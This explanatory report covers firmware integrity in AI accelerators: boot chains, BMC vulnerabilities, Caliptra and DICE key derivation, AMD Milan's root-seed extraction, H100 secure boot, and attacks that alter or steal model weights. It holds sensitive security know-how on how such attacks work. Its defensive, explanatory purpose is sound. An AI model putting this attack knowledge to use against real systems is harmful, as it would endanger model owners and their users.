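# Open, auditable standards for firmware integrity and runtime protection in AI accelerators

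## Firmware on AI accelerators and who might tamper with it

An AI accelerator is a chip built or mainly used to train and run AI models. Examples include data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) from NVIDIA and AMD, and Google's TPU. Each runs firmware, the low-level code that starts and manages the device, below the operating system and drivers. The chip's vendor writes most of this code and ships it as a compiled binary, which customers can rarely read.

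Firmware integrity means that the code on a device is the code its rightful source approved. Runtime protection keeps other programs and people away from the model and user data in the chip's memory after start-up. Chip companies have built mechanisms for both and have begun to publish some of the designs, such as Caliptra, an open-source security block started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Customers still have few ways to check a vendor's security claims on an installed machine, and an open, auditable standard would have to provide those checks.

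### From power-on to a running model

In a server with eight GPUs, a separate small computer on the board, the baseboard management controller (BMC), is already running before the main processor executes anything. In the usual sequence described in *Securing the Boot Process*, the BMC configures the hardware and then lets the main processor out of reset, though on some systems another chip, the platform controller hub, does this. The processor loads its boot firmware, UEFI, from a flash chip on the board. UEFI then loads a bootloader from disk, which loads the operating system.

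The BMC keeps running after that, independently of the operating system. Administrators use it to monitor temperatures, change start-up settings, control the keyboard and screen remotely, and install firmware updates. Some of this works even while the server is off.

Meanwhile, each GPU starts itself. On recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, a small boot processor inside the chip runs first. It executes code fixed in the silicon at the factory and loads more firmware from a flash chip on the GPU's own board. That flash chip also holds the video BIOS, which got its name when these cards drove monitors. On a data-centre card, the video BIOS contains board settings, such as clock speeds and memory timings, and the short routines that apply them. Later, when the operating system loads NVIDIA's driver, the driver loads a much larger firmware file from the server's ordinary disk onto the GPU system processor,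 another core inside the chip. This core does management work that the driver once did on the server's main processor. Other vendors divide the work differently, but their accelerators also have internal controllers with firmware.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a typical network in which links such as NVLink join the accelerators within a rack and InfiniBand-type networks join the racks. Network cards run their own firmware, and in many clusters they read and write GPU memory without going through the main processor. Tampered firmware on a network card could therefore reach a model held in that memory.

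Finally, the serving software copies the model from storage into the fast memory beside each GPU, and the model starts answering requests. By then, at least six pieces of firmware, usually from several companies, have run underneath it. The true count is higher because drives and even fans also have firmware.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and weights

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, commonly 256 or 384 bits long, computed from the file's contents by a fixed mathematical procedure. The same file always yields the same hash, changing one bit yields an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash. An *encryption key* is a long secret number used to scramble data and, in the simplest schemes, to unscramble it. Without the key, the scrambled data looks random.

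A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The vendor keeps the private key secret and builds the public key into the chip. To sign a piece of firmware, the vendor hashes it, then uses the hash and the private key to compute the signature, a number that accompanies the file. The chip hashes the file and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash. If an attacker has changed even a single byte, the test fails, and the attacker can't compute a new signature without the private key. Passing the test shows that the firmware was signed with the vendor's private key, but signed firmware can still contain bugs or a back door, and a thief who has the private key can sign anything.

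Much of what these protections guard is *model weights*, the billions of numbers a model acquired in training that determine its output for a given input. Weights are just data, and a model with 70 billion of them, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, put the largest models in the terabytes.

### Changed answers and stolen weights

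An attacker with access below the operating system might try to change the model's behaviour, which is an attack on integrity, or copy the weights or users' data, which is an attack on confidentiality. A defence against one kind of attack can be useless against the other.

An attack on integrity could target a model that a company uses to write software. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes a scenario from a report by the security firm Eclypsium in which a subtle change to the running model could make it more likely to write code that checks security certificates less strictly or pulls in an unsafe library. The model still works and nothing has been stolen, but the programs it writes may have security holes.

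The harm RAND studied is the copying of model weights. An intruder who copies the weights from memory avoids the cost of training, which RAND cites as $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The intruder can then run the model without its owner's restrictions or monitoring. RAND estimated in 2024 that running it would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

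Large model weights are slow to copy, but their size does little to prevent tampering. One terabyte takes over two hours to move at a gigabit per second, and RAND counted the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders. But Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that University of Toronto researchers used Rowhammer, a memory-disturbance technique, to flip a single bit in GPU memory, which cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. An owner would quickly notice such crude damage. A subtle, targeted change takes more skill, but it also involves no bulk transfer for a network monitor to detect.

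### Five attackers

Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker has to begin with. Five starting positions cover most of the cases.

*Another tenant* is a customer who rents part of the same machine as the victim, or rents all of it before or after the victim does. This attacker is allowed to run code on the machine, but the code may affect other customers' parts of it or remain after the rental ends. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* cites a 2019 case, Cloudborne, in which an implant in a baseboard management controller (BMC) could persist from one cloud customer to the next.

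*A remote intruder* has used a stolen password or a software flaw to gain administrator rights on the operating system or the BMC, but has no physical access to the hardware.

*A dishonest operator* runs the machines, and may be a whole cloud company or one of its employees. As part of their job, operators have administrator rights, control the management network, choose which firmware version to install and have physical access to the rack. A customer who fears the operator can therefore rely on very little in the data center.

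*A supply-chain or physical attacker* has physical access to the hardware and may be a technician, a courier, a repair shop or a factory that assembles boards. The attacker can replace a flash chip, attach a probe to the wiring or sell fake hardware. Osborne mentions counterfeit chips entering global distribution channels.

*The vendor* designs the chip and holds the private key that makes firmware valid, so signature checks cannot stop it. A vendor might act on its own account, under government orders, or unwittingly after someone steals the key. In the best-known suspected case, which remains unproven, Chinese regulators were investigating NVIDIA's H20 chips for possible back-door access in August 2025, according to OECD's *China Faces AI Chip Security Risks Amid Nvidia Export Controversy* (2025). NVIDIA denied that its chips have back doors. A commenter on Schneier's post *China Accuses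 Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes Paul Triolo, a China technology expert at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, as sceptical of the charge.

### RAND's security levels

RAND sorted attackers by their resources instead of their position. After interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, its researchers defined five categories of attacker capacity and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from one co-author's company, counts 38 distinct attack vectors in the study. The researchers estimated how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, but these estimates are rough averages of expert opinion.

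*Security*, a talk that the research group FAR.AI put online, explains the levels by the attackers a system can hold off. A system at SL1 can hold off amateurs, one at SL2 can hold off professional but opportunistic attackers, and one at SL3 can hold off cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers the routine operations of the most capable state agencies, and a system at SL5 can withstand being a nation state's priority target.

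Attackers of the same type can fall at different RAND levels. A tenant may be an amateur with a credit card or an intelligence service behind a front company, and a remote intruder may be at any level. RAND places dishonest employees at SL3. Supply-chain tampering takes money and patience, so most of it belongs near the top of the scale. A vendor acting in bad faith has no level of its own, perhaps because RAND was advising AI companies on what they could do to protect their weights. RAND also limited the study to theft. It acknowledged that integrity is important but left it out of scope, so a data centre could do well on these levels and still have given little thought to attackers altering a model's answers.

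Several groups have continued this work. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with over 50 participants, including chip providers and AI labs, that is drafting a technical roadmap and a standard for SL5. The first revision focuses on work that organisations must plan years ahead, such as construction and hardware procurement. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the framework to research know-how, with 44 attack vectors and five levels of its own. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 overlay and on a RAND standard for SL3 for a July workshop. Another RAND speaker's talk was titled "Integrity First: Receipts Not Vibes", which suggests that the omission of 2024 is getting some attention. The draft by Guo and Tomlinson, open for comment until late September 2026, has separate sections on BMC threats and UEFI threats.

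### NVIDIA's study of management controllers

The most detailed evidence that this layer is weak comes from the chip vendor NVIDIA. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's offensive security team examined a BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI) that is common in data-centre servers. The team reverse-engineered a device image without source code, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits.

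The login protocol leaked a password hash to anyone who knew a valid username, a weakness publicly known since 2013. To find usernames, the team timed the controller's replies. The code compared names character by character and stopped at the first mismatch, so a slightly slower reply meant more correct characters. Once the team had a valid username, they could fetch the hash and guess the password offline. The firmware also encrypted its stored passwords but kept the keys beside them. Another flaw could be exploited without logging in. During a login attempt, the code copied unchecked input into a fixed-size space in memory, and overlong input could make the controller run the attacker's own instructions. The firmware lacked the standard mitigations that make such an exploit harder, such as randomising memory addresses.

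The team then moved from the BMC to the server. It used the remote keyboard and screen to change the bootloader's parameters and get a command line on the host's operating system without a user account. Secure Boot, which checks that each piece of start-up code has a valid signature, was off on that machine. Turning it on might not have helped, because the team also found an interface through which the BMC could write to the host's flash chip, and confirmed by testing that this was enough to disable Secure Boot.

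The flaws are in one supplier's package, and several of the exploits needed a BMC login first. The attack path reaches the host but not the firmware inside a GPU. Still, NVIDIA describes the package as widely deployed across the industry, and NVIDIA's own DGX H100 servers depend on a BMC. AMI has patched the flaws, and NVIDIA issued vulnerability notices in parallel to speed up the response. Eclypsium describes an earlier flaw in the BMC of NVIDIA's DGX servers, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. A remote attacker could have used it to plant a lasting back door with control over the models, their training data and their results.

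### The Eclypsium demonstration

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published a report, *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, on what an attacker could do with such a foothold. An account from Taipei by 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, describes two cases in which the researchers remotely altered a model's weights. In one, the model's output gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents the demonstration as joint work with NVIDIA. Eclypsium says such an attack takes under a minute and that users would not notice it.

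The attack happens after a model file has been checked. Software can check the file's hash or signature as it loads, but afterwards the weights are live data in memory. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the report's term for the result, an "integrity gap" between the file that passed the check and the state that produces the answers. Anything with enough privilege to write to that memory can create this gap. Geller names the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target.

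Eclypsium sells firmware security, so it gains when buyers worry about firmware. It also had ties to NVIDIA before the report, having announced in December 2025 that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). However, two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, according to 何, and the company briefed the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. Both sides can be right, because a protection that works may still be turned off or missing in a given data centre.

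The attacker in the demonstration already has deep access, so it is better evidence of what an attacker could do after breaking in than of how one could break in. NVIDIA's BMC study partly fills that gap by showing one way to get from the network to control of the host. The two exercises were separate, though, so it is an inference that they could be combined into a single attack.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

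Attackers have exploited BMC flaws. On 25 June 2025, CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of vulnerabilities for which it has evidence of real attacks. The flaw, which Eclypsium had disclosed that March, is in AMI's MegaRAC firmware and lets a remote attacker bypass the login. It was reportedly the first BMC vulnerability in the catalogue (Cybersecurity News, 2026). The entry doesn't identify the attackers or victims, and nothing in it is specific to AI systems. In December 2021, the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malware that was implanted in the management firmware of HP servers and wiped the servers' disks.

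Model weights have also leaked, by simpler routes than firmware tampering. RAND counts at least one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models, citing Meta in 2023 and Mistral in early 2024. Both companies had given the files to outsiders, Meta to approved researchers and Mistral to early customers, and someone passed them on. Thieves who can get weights this way have little reason to attack firmware.

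No public report describes tampered firmware on an AI accelerator in real use. That is weak reassurance, because security monitoring mostly runs in the operating system and often can't observe BMCs. NVIDIA's researchers warn that a BMC compromise is often difficult or even impossible to detect. To check for one, an owner would need a component that an intruder in the BMC can't rewrite.

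## The hardware root of trust

A *root of trust* is the small part of a chip whose correct behaviour designers assume and on which all later checks depend. Chips need one because an intruder who can alter firmware can also alter any firmware that checks it. The root of trust usually consists of start-up code fixed in the silicon, a secret number unique to the chip, and circuits for hashing and signing. Designers keep it small because no earlier check can catch its errors, and because much of it can't be changed after the chip leaves the factory.

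### Five roles

Vendors use the term for parts that do quite different jobs. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of the open-source security block, separates five roles:

- *Measurement*: hashing code and settings as the chip starts, and keeping the hashes where later software can't rewrite them.
- *Identity*: holding a secret unique to the chip and deriving signing keys from it, so that a remote party can tell which chip signed a report.
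- *Update*: accepting new firmware only if its signature is valid.
- *Detection*: noticing corrupted firmware or critical data.
- *Recovery*: restoring a good version after corruption, or when an administrator asks for it.

The update, detection and recovery roles come from NIST's guidelines on firmware resilience, SP 800-193. A chip can fill some of the five roles and not others, so a buyer learns little from the words "hardware root of trust" on a data sheet. For example, a chip that only measures firmware will record the hash of tampered code but still start it. Somebody then has to compare that hash with the expected one and act on the difference.

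### On the board or inside the chip

A root of trust can be a separate chip on the circuit board. The best-known example is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores start-up measurements and releases secrets only if they match the expected values. Another is Cerberus, a design Microsoft contributed in 2017 to the Open Compute Project, an industry group for open data-centre hardware. Microsoft's Azure cloud uses Cerberus to keep malware from persisting in the BMC. A separate chip works with processors from any vendor, and a server maker can add one without waiting for a new processor.

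The weakness of a separate security chip is its wiring. The chip typically checks firmware by reading the flash memory over the SPI bus, a few exposed wires. An attacker with access to the board can insert a small device, called an interposer, into those wires. The interposer supplies the genuine firmware when the security chip reads the memory and an altered version when the processor starts, so the processor runs firmware that the security chip never checked. CHIPS Alliance expects attackers "with reasonable skill" to be able to do this.

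The wires between a TPM and the processor have a similar problem. Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Azure, says they have historically been open to attackers who want to falsify measurements or steal the TPM's secrets. To address this, Microsoft, Google, Infineon and Intel developed Project Kirkland, which needs only firmware updates to authenticate the processor to the TPM and encrypt secrets in transit. It protects the TPM's connection but would not stop an interposer on the flash chip's wires.

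A root of trust inside the processor or accelerator can hash code after the code has entered the chip. No exposed wire then lies between the check and the execution, so an attacker has to open the package or disturb the chip from outside, which is harder but possible. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) recounts a 2021 experiment in which researchers sent voltage pulses into AMD processors and made the built-in security controller skip a signature check.

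Some accelerators use both arrangements. According to a reply in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the H100 GPU's chain of trust begins in an external chip "if present" and continues through three controllers on the GPU, including the GPU system processor. Two servers with the same GPU may therefore have different roots of trust. Microsoft and the chip maker Nuvoton developed Hydra, a management controller (BMC) with a built-in root of trust. Hydra can withhold a debug interface until the BMC has proved what firmware it is running.

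### How Caliptra makes a chip's keys

Caliptra is a block of circuitry that a chip designer copies into a larger chip, such as a processor, network card or accelerator. It contains a small RISC-V processor, its own memory, read-only boot code and cryptographic circuits. It is among the first parts of the chip to run after power-on.

Caliptra's keys begin as a random number in *fuses*, tiny elements that a chip can switch from 0 to 1 but never back. The chip's manufacturer burns in a scrambled 512-bit seed that differs from chip to chip. At each cold start, Caliptra's hardware unscrambles the seed to obtain the *unique device secret*, derives the first key from that secret, and then erases the secret. The unscrambling key is part of the circuit design, so every chip of that design has the same one. CHIPS Alliance expects such a shared key to become useless as protection within a number of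 quarters, because an attacker can extract it unnoticed by destroying one chip. The scrambling is therefore an extra obstacle, and the main protection is a rule that no replaceable software on the chip may read those fuses.

The read-only boot code directs the derivation without handling the secret. Keys stay in a *key vault*, a store that only the cryptographic hardware can read. According to slides from Hot Chips (2023), a conference on chip design, firmware, including the boot code, gets only a handle, which it can use to ask the hardware to sign something with a particular key. The vault can also limit a key to one use, such as signing. An attacker who takes over Caliptra's firmware might misuse a key for a while but couldn't copy it to another machine. If an engineer unlocks the chip for debugging, the hardware clears the vault and replaces the device secret with a publicly known value,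 so the chip can't pass for one in normal service while in that state.

Caliptra derives four main identities, each with its own key pair:

| Identity | What the key depends on | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID, the manufacturer's identity | The device secret | Never |
| LDevID, the owner's identity | The device secret and random numbers the owner can burn in | When the owner burns in a new number |
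| FMC alias | All of the above, the first replaceable firmware and the security settings | When that firmware or those settings change |
| Runtime alias | All of the above and the runtime firmware | When any of these changes |

The vendor signs a certificate for the IDevID in the factory. Each key then signs the certificate for the next, so a remote party who trusts the vendor can follow the signatures down to the firmware now running.

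The owner's identity is a precaution against theft of a chip's device secret before delivery. Someone in the supply chain who obtains that secret could impersonate the chip for as long as it is in service, because the IDevID never changes. An owner can guard against this by burning a fresh random number into the chip on arrival and registering the new LDevID. The thief can't derive the new key because they don't know the number.

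This works only under conditions that CHIPS Alliance specifies. The owner can't rely on the IDevID alone to authenticate the new key, because the thief can sign with the IDevID too. The registration therefore needs some other protection against an impostor on the network. A thief who reads the fuses later, for example while the chip is away for repair, also gets the owner's number. Each chip has only two 16-byte slots for these numbers, and a second-hand buyer may find both already used.

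### The DICE derivation

The identities follow a scheme called DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, from an industry standards body, the Trusted Computing Group. Each layer of code gets a secret that depends on the previous layer's secret and on the code itself:

Sₙ₊₁ = KDF(Sₙ, H(Cₙ₊₁))

Here Sₙ is the secret of layer n, Cₙ₊₁ is the code of the next layer, and H is a hash function. KDF is a key-derivation function, which mixes its inputs into a new secret from which nobody can recover the old one. In Caliptra the starting secret already includes the owner's random numbers, and the first step also mixes in the chip's security state, such as whether debugging is open.

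A toy example with three-digit secrets and hashes can be checked by hand. It has three layers: the read-only boot code (layer 0), the first replaceable firmware (layer 1) and the runtime firmware (layer 2). The key derivation function (KDF) squares the previous secret, adds the next layer's hash and keeps the last three digits. The chip's secret S₀ is 638, and the approved code hashes to 152 for layer 1 and 309 for layer 2. Then 638² + 152 = 407,196, so S₁ is 196, and 196² + 309 = 38,725, so S₂ is 725.

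If an attacker changes one byte of layer 1, the layer's hash might go from 152 to 871. The same steps then give 915 for S₁ and 534 for S₂, although layer 2 is untouched. If the attacker instead changes a byte of layer 2, and its hash goes from 309 to 540, only S₂ changes.

| Firmware on the chip | S₁ | S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Approved code in both layers | 196 | 725 |
| One byte changed in layer 1 | 915 | 534 |
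| One byte changed in layer 2 | 196 | 956 |

Real secrets are hundreds of bits long, and a real KDF has no shortcut backwards, as this one does.

Each layer's signing keys come from its secret, so tampered firmware can't sign with the keys of the approved version. It also can't easily pass as the approved version, because the boot code signs the certificate for the layer 1 key, and that certificate contains the hash of the code that the boot code loaded.

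DICE also helps a vendor recover from an ordinary bug. Suppose an attacker steals S₂ through a flaw in the runtime firmware. The vendor's corrected version has a different hash, so the chip derives a new S₂ that the attacker can't compute without S₁. This works only if each layer hides its secret before starting the next, as Caliptra's first replaceable firmware does by withholding S₁ from the runtime firmware.

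An attacker who steals S₀ can compute the keys for any firmware whose hash they know, even if the chip has never run it. DICE also does not check firmware after it loads, so firmware that an attacker hijacks in memory keeps the keys it received at start-up.

### Outside Caliptra's scope

The project's founders kept the design small so that competing companies would accept it without changes. Hot Chips compares Caliptra to a door that records who enters a room but not how the room is decorated. In the original arrangement, now called passive mode, the rest of the chip starts from its own boot code. That code hashes each piece of firmware and passes the hash to Caliptra, which stores and later signs it but doesn't decide whether the accelerator's main firmware may run.

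If the chip's own boot code reports a false hash, Caliptra signs a false record. CHIPS Alliance lists this attack in its threat table but leaves the countermeasure entry blank. A customer therefore has to trust the vendor's boot code as well as Caliptra's published design.

The specification also doesn't cover the chip's physical layout, including its built-in countermeasures, or the foundry's integration work, analogue circuits, testing after manufacture and certification. Attacks that open the package are out of scope, as is the security of the factory where the secrets are written into the fuses. Two chips with identical Caliptra code could therefore differ considerably in how well they protect the device secret. The factory gap matters in practice because, as CHIPS Alliance acknowledges, with Caliptra 1.0 alone someone between the chip and the vendor's signing service could submit their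 own key and receive a genuine certificate for it.

Caliptra's founders opened the project in October 2022, and the project's slide deck, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, dates version 1.0 to February 2024 and version 2.0 to April 2025. Version 2.0 added a *subsystem* around the original core, with a second processor for the chip maker's own security firmware, separate controllers for the fuses and the stages of the chip's life, and a recovery interface. In subsystem mode, Caliptra checks the signed firmware for the rest of the chip before that firmware runs, so it also takes on the update and recovery roles. In October 2025, CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the 2.1 chip design, which added key management for encrypted storage drives.

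The wider scope makes the trusted part bigger. CHIPS Alliance gave the earlier design's area as about 0.25 square millimetres and its start-up time as under 200 milliseconds. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft post (Bryankel, 2025), lists 1,640,145 logic gates in the full subsystem, about 62% of them in cryptographic circuits and key storage. Microsoft conference slides (2025) attribute 521,368 gates to the unit that handles cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. The subsystem closes part of the gap left by passive mode because it relies less on boot code that each vendor writes alone. But the second processor still runs firmware specific to each chip, which the vendor can keep closed.

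### Which chips contain Caliptra

The founders' plans for Caliptra are easier to establish than which products contain it. CHIPS Alliance describes it as a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips, meaning the companies have scheduled it for a coming generation. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an early article from a chip-industry newsletter, predicted in its headline that the technology would go into all data-centre chips. In October 2025 Bryankel reported "broad adoption" but named no chip. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) programme for an October 2026 conference covers a new version, 2.2, and new verification work with the non-profit company lowRISC, but it doesn't name a shipping chip either.

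Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its TCU family, which are control chips for server boards, not accelerators. They show one way to divide the roles, with Caliptra measuring the firmware of Axiado's own security block and that block handling update and recovery.

None of these sources names an accelerator on sale that contains Caliptra. Some may well contain it, since Google and Microsoft design their own accelerators and the phrase "cloud silicon" could include them. NVIDIA helped found the project, but its H100 came out in 2022, before Caliptra's first release. To find out, a customer would have to ask the vendor whether the exact chip contains Caliptra and, if so, which version and in which mode.

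OpenTitan is the other well-known open design. Google launched it with partners in 2019, and lowRISC hosts it. It began as a stand-alone security chip, so it fills more roles by itself than the first Caliptra did. However, a stand-alone chip also has the exposed wires described above. Later versions can be built into a larger chip. Many other roots of trust are proprietary, and one of those failed badly in 2026.

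### The EPYC Milan extraction

AMD's server processors have a built-in root of trust called the AMD Secure Processor. It supports SEV-SNP, AMD's form of confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's virtual machine in memory and isolates it from the company that runs the server. Before sending any data, the customer asks for a signed report of the machine's state, including the version of its security firmware. AMD introduced SEV-SNP with its third-generation EPYC processors, code-named Milan.

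Earlier AMD processors signed these reports with one fixed key. Anyone who stole it through a bug in old firmware could forge reports for new firmware too. For SEV-SNP, AMD made the key depend on the firmware's security version, a number from 0 to 255. In simplified form, firmware of version v receives a value made by hashing the chip's root seed 255 − v times. Newer firmware can hash its value further to get the values for older versions, but older firmware can't reverse the hash to get the values for newer ones. An attacker who takes over old firmware should be able to forge reports only for that version and older ones. Anyone who has the root seed, however, can compute the key for every version.

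Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, extracted the root seed from Milan processors in 2026 using software alone. AMD had published no account of how the chip protects the seed, so Shen and Qin reverse-engineered the protection. They found that the hardware blocked software from reading the seed's fuses but not from writing to them, which was enough to recover the seed. The attacker needs administrator control of the server and the ability to rewrite its firmware flash chip, which is possible through the BMC. A dishonest operator has both, and a remote intruder who has broken into the BMC and the host may have them too.

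With the seed, an attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released. The customer would see a genuine-looking signature on a report listing up-to-date firmware, and might send data or model weights to a machine whose operator can read them.

Updating the firmware doesn't restore trust. By 2021 AMD had fixed the flaw that first lets an attacker run code on the Secure Processor, and it had raised the version number so that the old firmware could no longer access the current keys. But Milan has no rollback protection for this stage of start-up, and the boot code that accepts the old firmware can't be changed. An operator can therefore reinstall the old version, take the seed, and put the new version back. All later updates derive their keys from the same seed, so the operator can compute those too. After that, a customer can't rely on a report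 of up-to-date firmware to know what the machine is running.

AMD saw no need to act. In its reply of 29 April 2026, which Shen and Qin reproduce, the company pointed out that the extraction depends on an earlier attack, which itself uses a flaw already disclosed. AMD's security bulletin of 12 May, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), covers only that earlier attack and doesn't mention the seed. It describes the attack as a legacy problem that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that isn't possible on newer firmware. AMD's answer is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers and controls who can rewrite the flash chips. It doesn't help a cloud customer, because SEV-SNP is supposed to protect that customer from the operator, and the operator chooses which firmware to install.

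Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack on only one model, the EPYC 7413, and found that AMD's two later processor designs, Zen 4 and Zen 5, don't have the flaw it exploits. The EPYC 7413 is a server processor rather than an accelerator, but a customer who rents a GPU for confidential work generally relies on the server's processor too.

They propose two main fixes for future chips. One is to block writing to the seed's fuses after manufacture. The other is to derive keys in a way similar to DICE, using a hash of the actual firmware instead of a version number, so that malicious firmware labeled with a high version couldn't obtain the keys of a genuine release. This would close one of the two routes they found to the seed. It would also give AMD less flexibility, since the company could no longer issue several firmware releases under one security version or let new firmware derive the keys of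 older versions.

Caliptra already derives its keys from code hashes, and CHIPS Alliance requires that replaceable software be unable to read the secret fuses. In passive mode, though, the fuse hardware belongs to the chip's maker, and that is the part that failed in Milan. The owner's random numbers wouldn't necessarily help, because they are also stored in fuses. Outsiders can read Caliptra's boot code before a chip is manufactured, as NCC Group (2023) did for Microsoft, but any flaw they miss will be permanent, as Milan's was.

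## Secure boot and firmware updates

In *secure boot*, each piece of start-up code runs only if its digital signature is valid. Code fixed in the silicon checks the first piece of firmware, and each piece that passes then checks the next, forming a chain of trust. Secure boot also protects updates, because a chip that checks signatures at every start will not run a tampered update even if an attacker installs it.

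### The H100's chain of trust

NVIDIA describes its H100 GPU's start-up in general terms, as a secure and measured boot that begins in an on-chip root of trust. An NVIDIA engineer explained in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* that the boot chain runs from an external security chip, if the board has one, through three controllers inside the GPU: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2).

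The external chip controls the flash memory on the GPU's board, including updates. It checks the FSP's firmware before loading it, and the FSP's read-only boot code then checks it again. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) identifies the external chip as Microchip's CEC1736.

The GSP's firmware comes from the server's disk, in two files: a small loader and a much larger resource manager. NVIDIA ships both with its driver. Gu and colleagues followed the loading process by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source driver, and their account largely matches the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*:

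1. The driver puts both files in the server's ordinary memory. It sends the FSP the loader's address, its hash, a signature and the public key for checking that signature.
2. The FSP copies the loader and checks its signature.
3. The loader copies the resource manager into the GPU's memory and checks it.
4. The loader starts the resource manager on the GSP.

The FSP has to copy the file before checking it. An intruder with administrator rights can change the server's memory at any moment, so if the FSP checked the file there and copied it afterwards, the intruder could replace the file between the two steps (a time-of-check to time-of-use attack).

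An intruder could replace the public key in step 1 with their own and send a matching signature, so the check gives no protection unless the FSP also compares the key with a value stored in the chip. The FSP presumably makes this comparison, but the kernel documentation doesn't describe it.

The SEC2 link is the least clear. Gu and colleagues couldn't observe how the GSP starts SEC2, because it happens inside the GPU. According to the Linux kernel documentation, SEC2 has no part in loading the GSP's firmware on the H100 or the later Blackwell generation, but Gu and colleagues found driver code suggesting that it can on Blackwell. In a talk, NVIDIA also assigned the FSP some security duties that its patents assign to SEC2. Gu and colleagues think this difference doesn't affect security, since a user has to trust both controllers anyway. It would matter to an auditor, who needs to know which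 firmware to examine.

| Link | Documented by NVIDIA or the Linux project | Inferred by outsiders or still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| External chip to FSP | Two separate checks of the FSP's firmware | The external chip's model (inferred) |
| FSP to GSP loader | SHA-384 hash and 3,072-bit RSA signature | How the FSP validates the public key (unknown) |
| Loader to resource manager | The loader checks the resource manager | Copying before checking (inferred) |
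| GSP to SEC2 | The order only | How the GSP starts SEC2 and what it checks (unknown) |

Firmware signatures don't cover every setting. Software can change the confidential-computing mode, memory error correction and NVLink configuration through the FSP without a firmware update. Two H100s with identical, validly signed firmware can therefore run with different protections.

### Protection, detection and recovery

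A chip that rejects tampered firmware may be safe but unable to start, so NIST's guidelines on firmware resilience, SP 800-193, cover repair as well as prevention. The 2017 draft by Regenscheid explicitly included graphics processors and server management controllers, and it set out the principles of protection, detection and recovery. Protection means keeping firmware and critical data intact, for example by accepting only authenticated updates. Detection and recovery correspond to the root-of-trust roles of the same names.

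CHIPS Alliance lists the requirements that apply to Caliptra. For protection, software must not be able to alter critical firmware in memory while that firmware runs, and critical data may be changed only by the device itself or through defined interfaces. For detection, a device must verify its firmware before running it, and an attack that corrupts the firmware must not by itself defeat the detection mechanism.

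Other items are only recommendations. For example, a detection mechanism "should" be able to start recovery, send a notification and log the event, so a device could meet the mandatory detection rules without recording an attack. Caliptra's core leaves most of the update and recovery requirements to other parts of the system.

NIST published the final version of Regenscheid's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018) in May of that year and doesn't appear to have revised it, since its catalogue still listed the 2018 text in February 2026. Newer projects still build on the guidelines. The Open Compute Project cites them in a secure-boot document that covers all replaceable firmware in a system's devices, including the BMC. *Firmware Resiliency*, from OpenPRoT, an open project for board-level roots of trust, also adopts the three principles. In June 2026, its sections on how to apply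 them were still marked "TBD".

### Signed firmware with a flaw

Validly signed code can still be unsafe. Gu and colleagues tested an H100 in confidential-computing mode, which is meant to protect a customer's work from the server's operator. The driver and the GSP exchange commands through server memory that the operator can read and change. Both encrypt the contents of each command but leave most of the accompanying data readable, including the pointers that track which commands each side has written and read. An operator who changes those pointers might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands.

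Secure boot can't catch this kind of weakness because the chip is running exactly what NVIDIA signed. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. Fixing such a flaw requires new firmware or a new driver, but the flawed version's signature remains valid.

### Old versions and rollback protection

An attacker can take advantage of that by reinstalling an old version with a known flaw, as an operator could on AMD's Milan processors.

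*Rollback protection* uses a hardware counter. In Caliptra, the signed part of each firmware image includes a *security version number*, and the chip stores a minimum value in fuses. The minimum can only rise because fuses can't be reset. If the firmware's number is lower than the minimum, the chip does not start it, even if the signature is valid.

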